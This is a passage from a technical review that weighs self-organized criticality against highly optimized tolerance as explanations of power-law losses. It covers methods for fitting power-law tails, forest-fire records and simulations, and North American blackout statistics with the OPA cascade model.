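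Real systems probably involve both kinds of optimization. A railway can cut its total slack and still put most of what remains at its busiest junctions. The delay and inventory models cannot represent this, because they give every train or firm the same buffer. Fixing the total buffer in these models and letting operators distribute it freely would show whether good placement keeps the network away from the critical point or only lets operators cut more slack before the network reaches it.

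## What loss data can and cannot say about the mechanism

A critical branching process produces losses with a tail exponent of 1/2. The PLR model gives the same exponent for a two-dimensional forest, and so does the spatial HOT model if the density of sparks falls as the inverse cube of distance. The durations of delay episodes just above a critical buffer also have this exponent. Even an exact measurement of 1/2 in a record of losses would therefore be no reason to prefer one of these explanations to another.

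Sceptics argue that a power law does not identify any mechanism, because power laws also arise in systems with neither a critical point nor optimization.

### Power laws without criticality or design

Suppose that a loss starts at size m and grows exponentially at rate g, so that its size after time t is m × e^(gt). Something eventually stops it, and the chance that it is still growing at time t is e^(−λt). The loss reaches size l only if it is still growing at time ln(l/m)/g. Therefore

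P(loss ≥ l) = e^(−λ ln(l/m)/g) = (l/m)^(−λ/g)

This is a power law with tail exponent λ/g. If a computer worm doubles the number of infected machines every hour, and someone has an even chance of stopping it in each hour, the exponent is 1. If an even chance of stopping it takes two hours, the exponent is 1/2. But the power law depends on exponential growth. A fire that spreads outward at a steady speed burns an area proportional to t², so the same stopping rule gives a stretched exponential, in which the chance of a loss larger than l falls as e^(−c√l), a thinner tail than that of any power law.

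Random growth with a floor also produces a power-law tail. Suppose a firm doubles in size with probability 1/3 each year and halves with probability 2/3, but never shrinks below some minimum. In the long run, the number of firms above a given size halves each time that size doubles, so the tail exponent is 1. Without the floor, the logarithm of a firm's size is a sum of independent steps, so sizes approach a lognormal distribution. The lognormal is the usual alternative to the power law partly because such a small change in the rules can produce one or the other.

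Pooling records can also produce a heavy tail, even when none of the separate records has one. Suppose fire sizes in each district follow a thin-tailed exponential distribution with an average of 1/r hectares, and r is exponentially distributed across districts with an average of 1/b. If every district contributes the same number of fires, the chance that a fire in the pooled record burns at least l hectares is b/(b + l), which has a tail exponent of 1. With b = 10 hectares, one fire in 100 burns 990 hectares or more.

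Finally, a system may pass on an existing heavy tail. A fault that cuts off one randomly chosen city affects as many customers as the city has. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) reports a tail exponent of 1.37 ± 0.08 for the populations of American cities and 1.3 ± 0.3 for the customers affected by American blackouts. The agreement may be a coincidence, but even so, the exponent alone is not evidence of a cascade. HOT's reliance on a wide range of spark probabilities raises a similar doubt.

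### Fitting a tail

Researchers must establish that losses follow a power law before asking what caused it. They long did this by fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes, a practice that goes back to Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the late 19th century. Clauset and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 artificial values with a true tail exponent of 1.5. Lines fitted to the histogram gave exponents between about 0.2 and 0.5, with error estimates far smaller than the actual errors. Lines fitted to the cumulative curve gave much more accurate exponents.

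They recommend maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed losses most probable. For n losses x₁, x₂, … above the cutoff m, the estimate and its standard error are

α = n / Σ ln(x_i/m), with standard error α/√n

On the artificial data this gave 1.50 ± 0.02.

Separating a tail exponent of 0.5 from one of 0.6 by two standard errors takes about 245 losses above the cutoff in each of the two records. Separating 1.3 from 1.4 takes about 1,460 in each, because the standard error grows with the exponent. Losses below the cutoff don't count, and they often make up most of the record. In one data set of 9,101 terrorist attacks, only 547 were above the cutoff.

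The cutoff m is uncertain. Setting it too low includes losses that do not follow the power law and distorts the exponent, while setting it too high discards usable data. Clauset and colleagues try every possible m, fit an exponent to the losses above it, and measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the observed cumulative curve and the fitted one. They keep the m with the smallest distance. About 50 losses are enough for a reasonable exponent when m is known, but finding m in a deliberately difficult test took about 1,000. For the terrorist attacks, α/√n is 0.06, whereas their published error is 0.2, presumably because it includes uncertainty about the cutoff.

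Maximum likelihood estimation gives a power-law exponent for any data, even data that don't follow a power law. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) points out that the estimate depends on the losses only through their geometric mean. A thousand fires of exactly 20 hectares each, with a lower cutoff of 10 hectares, would therefore give a tail exponent of 1.44 with a standard error of 0.05.

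After fitting a power law to the loss record, one can test the goodness of fit by generating many artificial records from the fitted law, fitting a new power law to each, and finding the share that lie further from their own fitted curves than the real record does from its curve. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if this share, the p-value, is 0.1 or less. A high p-value is weak support when the record is short. In their simulations with 100 losses, samples from a lognormal and even from an exponential distribution typically passed the test.

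The last step is to compare the power law with other distributions by testing which makes the data more probable and whether the difference could be due to chance. Of 24 data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws, 17 passed the goodness-of-fit test, while wildfires and earthquakes were among those that failed. Only one data set, word frequencies in *Moby-Dick*, fitted a power law well and made all the alternatives look implausible. Clauset and colleagues could exclude the lognormal only for web download sizes, where the power law also failed. For blackouts, they could not firmly exclude even the exponential.

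For almost a dozen data sets, including fires, solar flares and earthquakes, a power law with an exponential cutoff at large sizes fitted clearly better than a pure power law. This does little to separate SOC from HOT, because a branching ratio slightly below one, a risk-averse designer as in COLD, and the finite size of a forest all produce a cutoff.

The choice between a power law and a lognormal matters most for losses larger than any on record. Clauset and colleagues used a particular lognormal as a test case, keeping only values above 15. On a very long record of such values, maximum likelihood would give a tail exponent of 1.03. The two distributions then imply these chances that a loss above the cutoff reaches a given size:

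| Size, as a multiple of the cutoff | Lognormal | Fitted power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 110 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 1,200 |

A record of 100 losses would contain about eight or nine that reach ten times the cutoff and probably none that reach 100 times, so the two would be hard to tell apart. Marković and Gros suggest assuming a power law in such cases because it is the simplest description. That is reasonable for summarizing the data, but here it would overstate the chance of the largest losses by a factor of 60.

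### Losses that come in clusters

These tests assume that losses are independent, but earthquakes have aftershocks, and a dry summer can bring several large fires. According to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), data from complex systems violate this assumption in virtually every case of interest.

Gerlach and Altmann (2019), in *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, built an artificial series that follows a power law exactly in the long run, but in which each value depends on the one before. The standard test nearly always wrongly rejected the power law when the series was long. Values had to be about 407 places apart to be effectively independent, so a series of 100,000 values contained only about 245 independent observations. The true uncertainty in the exponent is then about 20 times what α/√n gives with n = 100,000.

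Gerlach and Altmann found the same problem in a catalogue of 59,555 earthquakes in southern California. The standard test rejects the usual law for earthquake sizes, a power law in energy, but this rejection holds only if earthquakes about 100 places apart in the catalogue (roughly 20 days) are independent. Gerlach and Altmann conservatively estimated that earthquakes must be 791 places apart to be independent. At that spacing, the catalogue is equivalent to only about 75 independent earthquakes, so few that many wrong distributions would also pass the test. Their correction therefore removes an unjustified rejection without adding much support for the law, and they note that failing to reject a law never confirms it.

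Moore, Yan and Altmann (2022), in *Non-parametric power-law surrogates*, test for a power law without first fixing an exponent. They break each value in a record into its prime factors and redistribute the factors at random, so 12 and 35 could become 20 and 21. The product of the values stays the same. If independent values follow a power law, their joint probability depends only on that product, so the new record is exactly as likely as the old one whatever the exponent. The shuffling can also preserve patterns in the order of the values, which allows for some dependence between them.

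With this method, a power law is rejected for solar flares and earthquakes when the events are treated as independent, but mostly not when the shuffled records keep short-range correlations. The results also depend on the test statistic and on how the data are rounded. For terrorist attacks, the power law passes easily when the test uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (p = 0.94) but fails when it uses the average of the data (p = 0.03). For the same 1,711 solar flares, Clauset and colleagues found a p-value of 1.00, while Moore and colleagues, who first rounded the intensities to coarse whole numbers, found values below 0.01. If careful analysts can disagree this much about whether a power law fits, a good fit is weak evidence for a theory of what produced the data.

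### A survey of 64 distributions

Aschwanden and Scholkmann (2025), in *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality*, collected 64 fitted size distributions covering 25 phenomena and judged 80% of them nearly consistent with SOC. Their version of SOC assumes that the chance of an avalanche at least L long falls as L^(−2), that its volume grows as L^2.5, and that its peak output is proportional to its volume. The exponent 2.5 is midway between 2 for a surface and 3 for a solid. These assumptions give a tail exponent of 2/2.5, or 0.80, for peak output, and similar arguments give 0.67 for total energy and 1 for duration. The model has no grid or toppling rule, and it assumes the power law rather than deriving it from a process that drives a system to a critical point.

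The survey probably could not have favoured a rival mechanism. The 52 distributions behind its 80% figure are those with tail exponents of 1.5 or less. The text describes them as fits that span at least three orders of magnitude, but the results table contains only 28 such fits. HOT's values for two-dimensional forests, 1/2 and 3/2, would both have fallen in the accepted group. The 52 exponents average 0.99, with a spread of 0.30. The one-dimensional PLR model and the example of growth with a floor both give an exponent of 1, which is closer to that average than the predicted 0.80 is. Aschwanden and Scholkmann did not test HOT or any other mechanism against the same data.

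The 64 cases are also not separate pieces of evidence, because the survey counts up to five fits of the same data, including five each for the words in *Moby-Dick* and for American surnames. Nothing obviously builds up slowly and escapes suddenly in either, so a theory that fits them and earthquakes probably doesn't describe anything special about earthquakes.

The survey is more useful for showing how uncertain the exponents are. Aschwanden and Scholkmann estimate that published density exponents are uncertain by about 15%, although studies typically report 1%. Five fits to what they describe as the same earthquake catalogue gave tail exponents of 0.64, 0.71, 0.85, 1.28 and 2.04. They suspect that 2.04 is a misprint and consider 0.64 invalid. They average 0.71 and 0.85 to get 0.78, which is close to the prediction, and leave out their own new value of 1.28.

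Their conclusions are narrower than the 80% suggests, because they regard the match as established only for solar flares, earthquakes and forest fires. The flares are the best case, with six fits from three instruments averaging 0.79 ± 0.06. This agrees with 0.80, although some of the fits are older than the model, so it did not predict them.

### Evidence that separates the accounts

In one case that Carlson and Doyle raised, even a perfect record of losses would not show whether a forest had been optimized. If an owner optimizes only the density of a random forest, its fires have the same sizes and shapes as those in any other random forest at the critical density.

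Vorobeychik and colleagues treat a small exponent as a sign of SOC and a large one as a sign of HOT. This distinction works for the simplest forest models on a two-dimensional grid, where the critical value is 0.055 and HOT gives at least 0.5, but not when the SOC candidate behaves like a branching process, whose exponent is also 0.5. Marković and Gros prefer to compare whole distribution curves from systems of different sizes, because these differ more between types of critical point than exponents do. That is a better test of whether a system is critical, but it still can't determine what made the system critical.

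Most of the evidence that can separate SOC from HOT concerns how a system is built or how it reacts to change:

| Evidence | Expected under SOC | Expected under HOT | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Irregular, and on average the same everywhere | Barriers concentrated where triggers are likely | With many owners, barriers spread out evenly |
| Density or load | At or near the critical value | Well above the critical value for a random layout | Nobody knows the critical value for most real systems |
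| Shape of large events | Ragged, with holes of many sizes | Compact, ending at barriers | Mid-sized fires in the Drossel–Schwabl forest are nearly solid too |
| Trend with dimension | Thinner tails in higher dimensions | Heavier tails in higher dimensions | Real systems of different dimension differ in other ways |
| Triggers move elsewhere | Size distribution hardly changes | Large losses become much more common | Requires records of where triggers used to occur |
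| Intervention | Small rearrangements matter little, and the system drifts back after a one-off change in density | Small rearrangements can change everything, and the system stays altered until someone redesigns it | Operators may respond and restore the old state |

Layout is often the easiest of these to check, because it requires only a map of the barriers and a record of where trouble starts. The ratio used by Vorobeychik and colleagues can then measure how well the barriers match the places where trouble starts. A ratio near one means no match, which counts against a single well-informed designer but not against optimization by many separate owners. A high ratio is good evidence that someone, or natural selection, put protection where it was needed, but not that this placement caused the heavy tail. Showing that would also require evidence that the largest losses occur in the places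 with the least protection.

A change in where triggers occur is a more direct test of the second kind of fragility. This sometimes happens, as when a new road brings campfires to a remote part of a forest. A later rise in the rate of large fires is evidence of this fragility only if the road changed where fires start, not just how many start. Weather and fuel can change in the same years, so a comparison with similar forests that got no road would be much stronger evidence than a before-and-after count.

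An intervention could distinguish the two mechanisms even when the owner adjusts only density. Suppose sparks became rarer and landed in only one season out of three. The owner would then do better to plant every cell, moving the forest far beyond its critical point, because a full forest would survive two seasons in three and yield 0.67 on average, compared with 0.59 at the critical density. In the self-organized forest, rarer lightning would only let the density rise gradually until the next large fire reduced it again.

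## Forest fires as the test case

Proponents of both SOC and HOT have compared their model forests with records of real fires. Malamud, Morein and Turcotte (1998), in *Forest fires*, made the first comparison, in support of SOC. They used records of 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land from 1986 to 1995, 164 in Alaskan forests, 298 in the Australian Capital Territory, and 120 of the largest fires in the western United States between 1150 and 1960, known from tree rings. The frequency of fires fell roughly as a power of the area burned, as it does in a simple self-organized forest model. Malamud and colleagues concluded that foresters could use small and medium fires to estimate the risk of large ones, as seismologists routinely do with earthquakes.

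The model only loosely resembled the fire records. *Accounting for Extremes in Modeling the Size and Likelihood of Large Fires* (Asadian, Zaerpour and colleagues, 2026) cites density exponents of about 1.3 to 1.5 from the 1998 paper, which correspond to tail exponents of 0.3 to 0.5. The self-organized forest has a tail exponent of about 0.15. At that value, a fire 10,000 times as large as another is only four times as rare, compared with 100 times as rare at 0.5.

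### The 2000 refit

Doyle and Carlson used this gap as evidence against SOC. They refitted the data on the 4,284 fires with the PLR model, setting b to 2 because a forest is two-dimensional. That left two constants to adjust. One sets the size below which the curve flattens, and the other moves the whole curve up or down, so neither changes the slope of the tail. The curve, with a tail exponent of 1/2, ran almost exactly through the data, while a slope of 0.15 was far too shallow. Setting b to 3/2, for a tail exponent of 0.67, also gave a visibly worse fit. Setting b to 2 also fit the other three records.

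Doyle and Carlson judged these fits from a plot and reported no statistical test. The lack of a test hardly matters for telling 0.5 from 0.15, but it matters more for the claim that 1/2 is the right value.

They also pointed to brush fires in California, which fitted b = 1 and so had a steeper tail. They attributed this to unusually rugged terrain, which they said breaks the land into regions with a dimension below two. This would agree with the trend HOT predicts. But five years later, Carlson, Doyle and three colleagues studied another rugged area of Californian brushland and found a tail exponent of 1/2, so ruggedness alone cannot explain the steeper tail.

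### Los Padres

The later study, *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (Moritz, Morais and colleagues, 2005), used the fire history of Los Padres National Forest. The forest covers 8,700 km² of central coastal California, most of it chaparral, a dense shrubland that burns readily. About 800 fires burned 9,900 km² there between 1911 and 1995. The 15 largest fires accounted for half of that area, and the 124 largest accounted for 90%.

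Moritz and colleagues described the record with a PLR curve that has a cutoff at each end:

P(fire ≥ l) ∝ (C + l)^(−1/2) − (C + L)^(−1/2)

They set C to 0.1 km² and L to 1,000 km², close to the smallest and largest fires on record. Replacing the exponent 1/2 in this formula with the values from other models, and counting only fires of at least 0.1 km², gives:

| | Los Padres record | α = 0.15 (SOC forest) | α = 0.5 (PLR model) | α = 1.5 (spatial HOT model) |
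|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median fire | 0.8 km² | 3.8 km² | 0.7 km² | 0.2 km² |
| Average fire | 12 km² | 68 km² | 14 km² | 0.5 km² |

Only the PLR value is close to the observed one. The spatial HOT model would fail whatever lower cutoff is chosen, because its tail exponent of 3/2 keeps the average fire size below about 3.4 times the median, and the average at Los Padres is 15 times the median.

To study what could produce such a curve, Moritz and colleagues used a detailed fire simulator called HFire to model 500 years of fires in the Santa Monica Mountains in southern California, a smaller area (900 km²) with similar vegetation. HFire divides the landscape into cells 100 metres wide and calculates the speed of a fire with standard equations from the fuel, slope, wind and humidity in each cell. A fire goes out wherever it advances more slowly than about 120 metres per hour. Burnt vegetation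 grows back in stages. Each year has an average of eight ignitions, at random places and times, and four spells of Santa Ana winds, the hot, dry winds that accompany many of the region's largest fires.

The researchers took these settings from local fire histories and earlier studies. The simulated fires had realistic, fairly compact shapes, and a given place burned about once every 33 years. Their sizes followed the Los Padres record almost perfectly, except that the two largest simulated fires were smaller than the recorded ones because the simulation covered a smaller area. With a lower value of L, the PLR curve fitted the simulation too.

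### A match without an optimizer

HFire does not optimize where protection is placed. Moritz and colleagues suggest that the optimization had already happened in nature. The simulator starts from maps of real vegetation, which has evolved and become organized under recurring fire, so accurate maps might preserve that organization. The researchers call this a working hypothesis and state that their findings do not prove HOT.

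One setting in the HFire simulator counts against the hypothesis. The heavy tail of fire sizes in the HOT forest depends on sparks being much more likely in some places than in others. HFire makes ignition equally likely everywhere, yet its fires still vary enormously in size, so the variation must come from something else, most plausibly the weather and the patches of old and young shrubs.

A defender of HOT could classify events by weather, with ordinary days as the common event and Santa Ana days as the rare one. This would require the landscape to have some limited resource that protects it on ordinary days but leaves it less protected on Santa Ana days. Moritz and colleagues acknowledge that the "resources" of the PLR model have no clear counterpart in a wild landscape.

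In some ways HFire is closer to the self-organized forest, since it also combines slow regrowth with occasional sparks. But its tail exponent is 0.5, and its fire sizes stop following the PLR curve when its settings are outside the realistic range. The original SOC theory predicted much less sensitivity to such details. The simulation is therefore better evidence against the simplest SOC model than for HOT.

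Moritz and colleagues also used HFire to simulate an invasion by a non-native annual grass, which became the usual vegetation for the first few years after a fire. Grass catches fire easily, so new fires spread through it before shrubs could return, and each fire left more land for the grass. Eventually most fires burned essentially the whole landscape. The size distribution became flatter, with a smaller tail exponent and an excess of very large fires.

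This resembles the fragility that HOT predicts, because the landscape withstood its usual fires but not the arrival of a new kind of plant. Still, a more flammable plant that fills the gaps between shrubs would produce larger fires in almost any model, including one with randomly placed vegetation. A sharper test would keep the amount of each kind of vegetation the same and shuffle its location. If large fires then became much more common, that would suggest the original arrangement had been limiting them, as HOT claims. If the curve hardly changed, the fit to the PLR model would have little to do with how the vegetation is arranged.

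### Who optimized the wilderness?

HOT applies most naturally to managed forests, where people clear fuel and build firebreaks in places they consider dangerous. But the tree-ring record, which consists largely of fires that nobody fought, fits the same curve. Doyle and Carlson took this as a sign that the PLR model may also apply to natural forests. Most fires spread as an expanding front and stop when something, such as a road or a river, absorbs their energy. The relation between the length of the barriers and the burnt area is therefore the same whether or not people manage the forest. Doyle and Carlson suggested that better fire prevention might shift the curve without changing its shape.

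This reply covers only half of the model. Geometry explains how barriers limit the burnt area, but not why a wild landscape would have more barriers where fires are common.

Moritz and colleagues argue that HOT does not strictly require an optimizer, and they prefer the word "organization" to "optimization". In their simplest ecological scenario, ecosystems tend towards as much plant growth as water, nutrients and sunlight allow, but vegetation that produces too much fuel burns too often to persist. Over many cycles of fire and regrowth, this could leave a landscape that withstands common fires but remains vulnerable to rare ones.

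They themselves raise two difficulties with the scenario. No known process selects among whole ecosystems as natural selection does among organisms. And some plants may benefit from being more flammable, or need fire to reproduce, so selection among plants need not reduce the area burned. They also warn against assuming that a consistent pattern in fire sizes must be beneficial.

Recently burned ground is a more concrete candidate for a natural barrier. *Wilderness shapes contemporary fire size distributions across landscapes* (Haire, McGarigal and Miller, 2013) examines American wilderness areas, where managers are more likely to let fires burn. It cites earlier research suggesting that reduced fuel can limit the size of later fires. But the self-organized forest has the same feedback between old burns and new ones. If HOT needs no optimizer and its barriers are old burns, its mechanism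 is hard to distinguish from self-organization.

### Exponents that vary

The PLR model gives the same tail exponent for every two-dimensional forest. Moritz and colleagues supported this by showing that the curves for the four records from 1998, the Californian records and the simulation nearly coincide when they are shifted but not reshaped.

Malamud, James Millington and George Perry found more variation in a broader survey of 88,916 fires on US Forest Service land between 1970 and 2000. Millington later summarized the work in *Characterizing wildfire regimes in the United States* (2007). According to Scientific American, they found power laws across the country, but the ratio of small fires to large ones fell from east to west. They suggested that differences in population and in how much people have broken up the forests might explain this.

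In Tanzania, the difference is larger. *Spatial distribution of temporal dynamics in anthropogenic fires in miombo savanna woodlands* reports a density exponent of 2.16 for burned patches between 1972 and 2011, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 1.16. In individual years, the tail exponent ranged from 0.89 to 1.53. The PLR model would need a dimension b of about 0.86 to produce 1.16, which is less than the dimension of a line.

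Manning and colleagues' distinction between dense and sparse barriers could explain the discrepancy, since a woodland where people set many small fires might fall between the two regimes. But a match to 1/2 is weaker evidence for a theory that allows any exponent from 1/2 to 3/2, unless someone measures barrier density independently and shows that it predicts the exponent.

Other researchers doubt that a single power law is the right curve. Asadian and colleagues fitted three distributions to 30,331 large American fires from 1984 to 2024, region by region: the lognormal, a power law that flattens at small sizes, and the Weibull, which has a thinner tail. The first two generally fitted the full range of fires best. For the very largest fires, those two did about equally well across 105 ecological regions, but the Weibull fitted best across ten larger administrative regions. The researchers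 conclude that the best curve depends on the region and scale, and that there is no universal law.

This weakens the practical advice from 1998. Asadian and colleagues found that curves fitted to the full range of fires could misjudge the probability of an extreme fire by a factor of up to 1,000. Moore and Altmann (2026), in *Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions*, found a similar problem in Australia's severe 2019–20 fire season, which earlier work had linked to a critical transition. A standard goodness-of-fit test gave little reason to reject a lognormal or a power law for these fires. But both distributions failed when Moore and Altmann compared the largest actual fire with the largest fires in artificial records, because they predicted much larger fires than the season produced.

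Moritz and colleagues had already warned in 2005 against extrapolating from small fires without an upper limit, because different factors can drive small and large fires. The Australian result is compatible with both SOC and HOT, since every real landscape eventually runs out of fuel. But it means that a straight line fitted to the small and medium fires is of little use for estimating the worst case.

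### Weather as a rival explanation

Weather may explain much of the heavy tail on its own. During Santa Ana conditions, humidity often falls below 5% and winds reach 80 km/h, so a fire can cross land that would normally stop it. If such days are rare, a record will contain many small fires and a few enormous ones, even if fires in any given weather are roughly similar in size.

A mixture of two thin-tailed distributions can nearly reproduce the median, average and standard deviation of fire sizes at Los Padres. Suppose 93% of fires start in ordinary weather and average 1 km², the other 7% start in extreme wind and average 155 km², and sizes within each group follow an exponential distribution. The median fire is then about 0.8 km², the average 12 km² and the standard deviation 57 km². At Los Padres, these figures are 0.8, 12 and 55.

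Two kinds of weather are too few to reproduce the whole curve. In the mixture, fewer than 2% of fires fall between 5 and 30 km², compared with about 12% in the PLR curve, which follows the real record closely. Continuous variation in real weather could fill the gap, as could differences in fuel and terrain. The result need not be an exact power law, which may be an advantage because the lognormal often fits just as well.

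*FireGen* (Hineman, Kleiber and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to large fires in Northern California between 1984 and 2023. Its simulator draws the area of each fire from a lognormal distribution whose centre depends on the region, the season and how dry the air is compared with normal. It has no critical point or optimizer, and its fires do not spread from cell to cell. Because weather is an explicit input, the simulator can be used to explore how fire sizes would change in a drier climate. But the researchers estimate the remaining variation from past fires, so the simulator does not explain why two fires in the same region and weather can differ so much.

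Weather can also act together with a critical point. *Power-law behavior reveals phase transitions in landscape controls of fire regimes* uses tree-scar records, often going back more than 200 years, to study low-severity fires in the American West. In its simulations, power laws appear only in limited parameter ranges, where the landscape is switching from one kind of control over fire to another. This supports a link between power laws and criticality, but not the claim that forests reach the critical point by themselves from almost any starting conditions.

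### Adding hills and wind to the grid

Neither toy forest includes the kind of variation found in real terrain, where the position of ridges does not depend on how often fires start nearby.

Florez, Suárez Morell and colleagues (2026), in *Topographic Disorder, Wind Coupling, and Directional Fire Spread*, place a random forest on artificial hills. A burning tree at height h_i ignites a neighbour at height h_j with probability

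e^(−β + γ(h_j − h_i)), capped at 1

where β is the strength of fire suppression and γ is the effect of slope. Fires spread more easily uphill, as real ones do. With β = 0.4 and γ = 1, a tree ignites its neighbour with probability 0.67 on flat ground. If the neighbour is higher by one unit (the standard deviation of heights), ignition is certain, but if it is lower by one unit, the probability is only 0.25. The cap means that fires lose more going down than they gain going up. A fire that climbs to a ridge therefore tends to stop there.

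Hills therefore make large fires harder to start. In a forest with trees on 80% of cells, a fire can cross smooth terrain if the probability of spread on flat ground is above about 0.67. On rough terrain with γ = 1, that probability must be above about 0.83, and on the roughest terrain, fires fail to cross even when it is 1. Wind has the opposite effect and lets fires cross at values of β two to four times as high.

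For SOC, this changes where the critical point is and how the forest behaves near it. Florez and colleagues found that the exponents describing the transition match neither ordinary percolation nor directed percolation, a standard model of spread in a preferred direction. But their forest does not organize itself, because β is fixed and trees never grow back. For HOT, the model shows that a landscape can have effective firebreaks without anyone placing them or selection producing them. So a record of fires that stop at compact, well-defined boundaries is weaker evidence of design than it seems.

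The shapes of real fires do not settle whether HOT or SOC explains them better. Florez and colleagues cite satellite measurements of burn scars around the Mediterranean with fractal dimensions of 1.90 to 1.95. The lower value is close to that of the critical random forest. Moritz and colleagues, by contrast, describe Californian fires as compact. But even compact fires would not be clear evidence for HOT, because mid-sized fires in the regrowing SOC forest are also nearly solid.

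In all the models so far, a firebreak stops every fire that reaches it. *Intermittency in Wind-Driven Fires* (Hébert-Dufresne, Kumar and Redner, 2026) drops that assumption. Its forest is a ring of cells with a constant wind. A fire gains one unit of intensity for each tree it burns, loses one for each empty cell it crosses, and goes out when its intensity reaches zero. For example, a fire that has burned three trees can jump a gap of two cells and reach the other side with intensity one.

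The outcome depends on how often lightning strikes. If strikes are very rare, trees fill more than half the ring between them, and then a single fire burns everything. If strikes are frequent, the density settles near one third and most fires stay small. In between, the forest alternates irregularly between periodic total destruction and long periods of smaller fires, whose burned areas act as firebreaks. The gaps between trees follow a power law, but fire sizes do not, since they have separate peaks for intermediate fires and for fires that burn the whole ring.

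So the slow growth and rare sparks of the self-organized forest do not guarantee a power law in fire sizes once fires can jump. Jumping fires would also threaten a HOT forest, because a fire in one of its large, supposedly safe patches would become the most intense and could cross into the next patch. Both conclusions are tentative, because the model has only one dimension and Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues have not yet compared it with real fires.

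### What the fires decide

The simplest self-organized forest-fire model does not fit the fires that Malamud and colleagues used to support it. Its tail exponent is too small, by far more than any plausible error in the Los Padres figures. A broader version of SOC remains tenable, in which regrowth and fire keep a landscape within a range where large fires are possible, but it does not predict a particular exponent.

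HOT's curve fits fire sizes better than SOC's, but no one has demonstrated that HOT's mechanism operates in wild forests. The curve also fits the results of a simulation with evenly spread ignitions and no optimizer. Weather, terrain and regrowth seem the simpler explanation for wild fires until an experiment, such as shuffling the vegetation map, shows that the arrangement of vegetation matters.

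Managed forests would be a fairer test of HOT, because people there place protection where they expect fires. The test would require a map of firebreaks and past ignitions, and a record of where the largest fires later burned. HOT predicts that the largest fires burned mostly where protection was thin because fires had been rare. If they instead crossed well-protected land on the windiest days, weather would be the better explanation, even in managed forests.

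## Power blackouts

Engineers planned every line and power station in a grid, so HOT ought to apply to blackouts if it applies anywhere. SOC has an equally concrete mechanism, in which rising demand pushes a grid towards its limits and blackouts prompt engineers to strengthen it. Proponents of both explanations have relied largely on the same American blackout records.

### Blackout sizes

Grid companies in North America had to report, among other things, any uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts (MW) for more than 15 minutes and any failure that left more than 50,000 customers without power for an hour. In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) analysed 22 years of these reports, from 1984 to 2006. They used Clauset and colleagues' method to choose the cutoffs and estimate the tail exponents for the whole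 continent and its two largest grids.

| Grid | Measure of size | Tail exponent | Cutoff | Blackouts above cutoff | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | MW | 1.16 ± 0.10 | 850 | 123 | 0.45 |
| West | MW | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 260 | 102 | 0.68 |
| East | MW | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 245 | 204 | 0.04 |
| North America | Customers | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 90,000 | 252 | 0.59 |
| West | Customers | 0.92 ± 0.11 | 82,000 | 70 | 0.99 |
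| East | Customers | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 110,000 | 153 | 0.37 |

The power law passes the goodness-of-fit test in every case except megawatts in the East. The stated errors are too small because they leave out uncertainty about the cutoff. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large blackouts in North America*, used the same source and years but adjusted sizes for population growth. They found exponents of 1.2 for megawatts and 1.14 for customers, with a cutoff of 291,000 customers. Clauset and colleagues' figure of 1.3 for customers came from a cutoff of 230,000. Higher cutoffs tend to give higher exponents, which suggests that the curve steepens towards large sizes and is not a pure power law.

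The tails look heavier elsewhere. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) lists density exponents that correspond to tail exponents of 0.6 for energy not supplied in Sweden and New Zealand, 0.7 for power lost in Norway, and 0.8 to 0.9 in China.

Averages are of little use when tails are this heavy. Western blackouts above 100 MW average about 1,500 MW, and about five happen each year. Carreras and colleagues calculate that a one-year average comes within 500 MW of the true value only 15% of the time, and a ten-year average only slightly more than half the time. They also estimate that blackouts above 1,000 MW carry more total risk than those between 100 and 1,000 MW, about twelve times as much if cost grows as size to the power 1.5, and two or three times as much if cost is proportional to size. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address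 the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) proposes measuring risk on a logarithmic scale instead.

Extrapolating beyond the record of past blackouts is risky. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Blackout Threat Unmitigated a Decade After the Northeast Went Dark*, Hines and colleagues estimate that a once-in-a-century blackout would be three times the size of the one in August 2003, which cut off 61,800 MW. That would be about 185,000 MW, more than would be lost if the entire western grid went down.

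Hines and colleagues also found that large blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006. One would expect this if companies offset each improvement in reliability by running the grid harder, but it could also mean that spending on protection only just kept pace with a growing grid.

### The OPA model

The leading SOC account uses a simulation called OPA, after Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the research centre PSERC and the University of Alaska. Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2004), in *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems*, combined fast cascades with slow growth and repair. A simplified round goes as follows:

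1. Demand grows slightly, and companies add generators to meet it.
2. A line fails at random.
3. Its power shifts to other lines according to the laws of circuits. The program adjusts the generators to keep every line within its limit, and cuts off customers only as a last resort.
4. Each line that is still at its limit fails with a fixed probability. If any fail, the program returns to step 3.
5. Once no more lines fail, the total demand cut off is the size of the blackout.
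6. Engineers raise the capacity of the lines that failed.

Dobson and colleagues explain the effect of loading with a simpler model, CASCADE. It has n identical components whose loads are spread evenly between some minimum and the level at which they fail. Each failure adds a load P to every other component. The branching ratio is then approximately

m = nP / (failure level − minimum load)

Suppose a grid has 1,000 lines with loads spread evenly between 50% and 100% of capacity, and each failure adds 0.04% of capacity to the load on every other line. The branching ratio is 1,000 × 0.0004 / 0.5, or 0.8. If demand rises until the least loaded line is at 60%, the ratio reaches 1. The average load has risen only from 75% to 80%, but failures that would have died out quickly can now spread across the whole grid.

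In the OPA model, a grid loaded well below its critical point has few blackouts, so demand keeps growing faster than engineers add capacity. Well above that point, frequent cascades lead to many upgrades, which reduce the loading. Dobson and colleagues report that these opposing pressures drive the simulated grid close to the critical point, where blackout sizes follow a power law.

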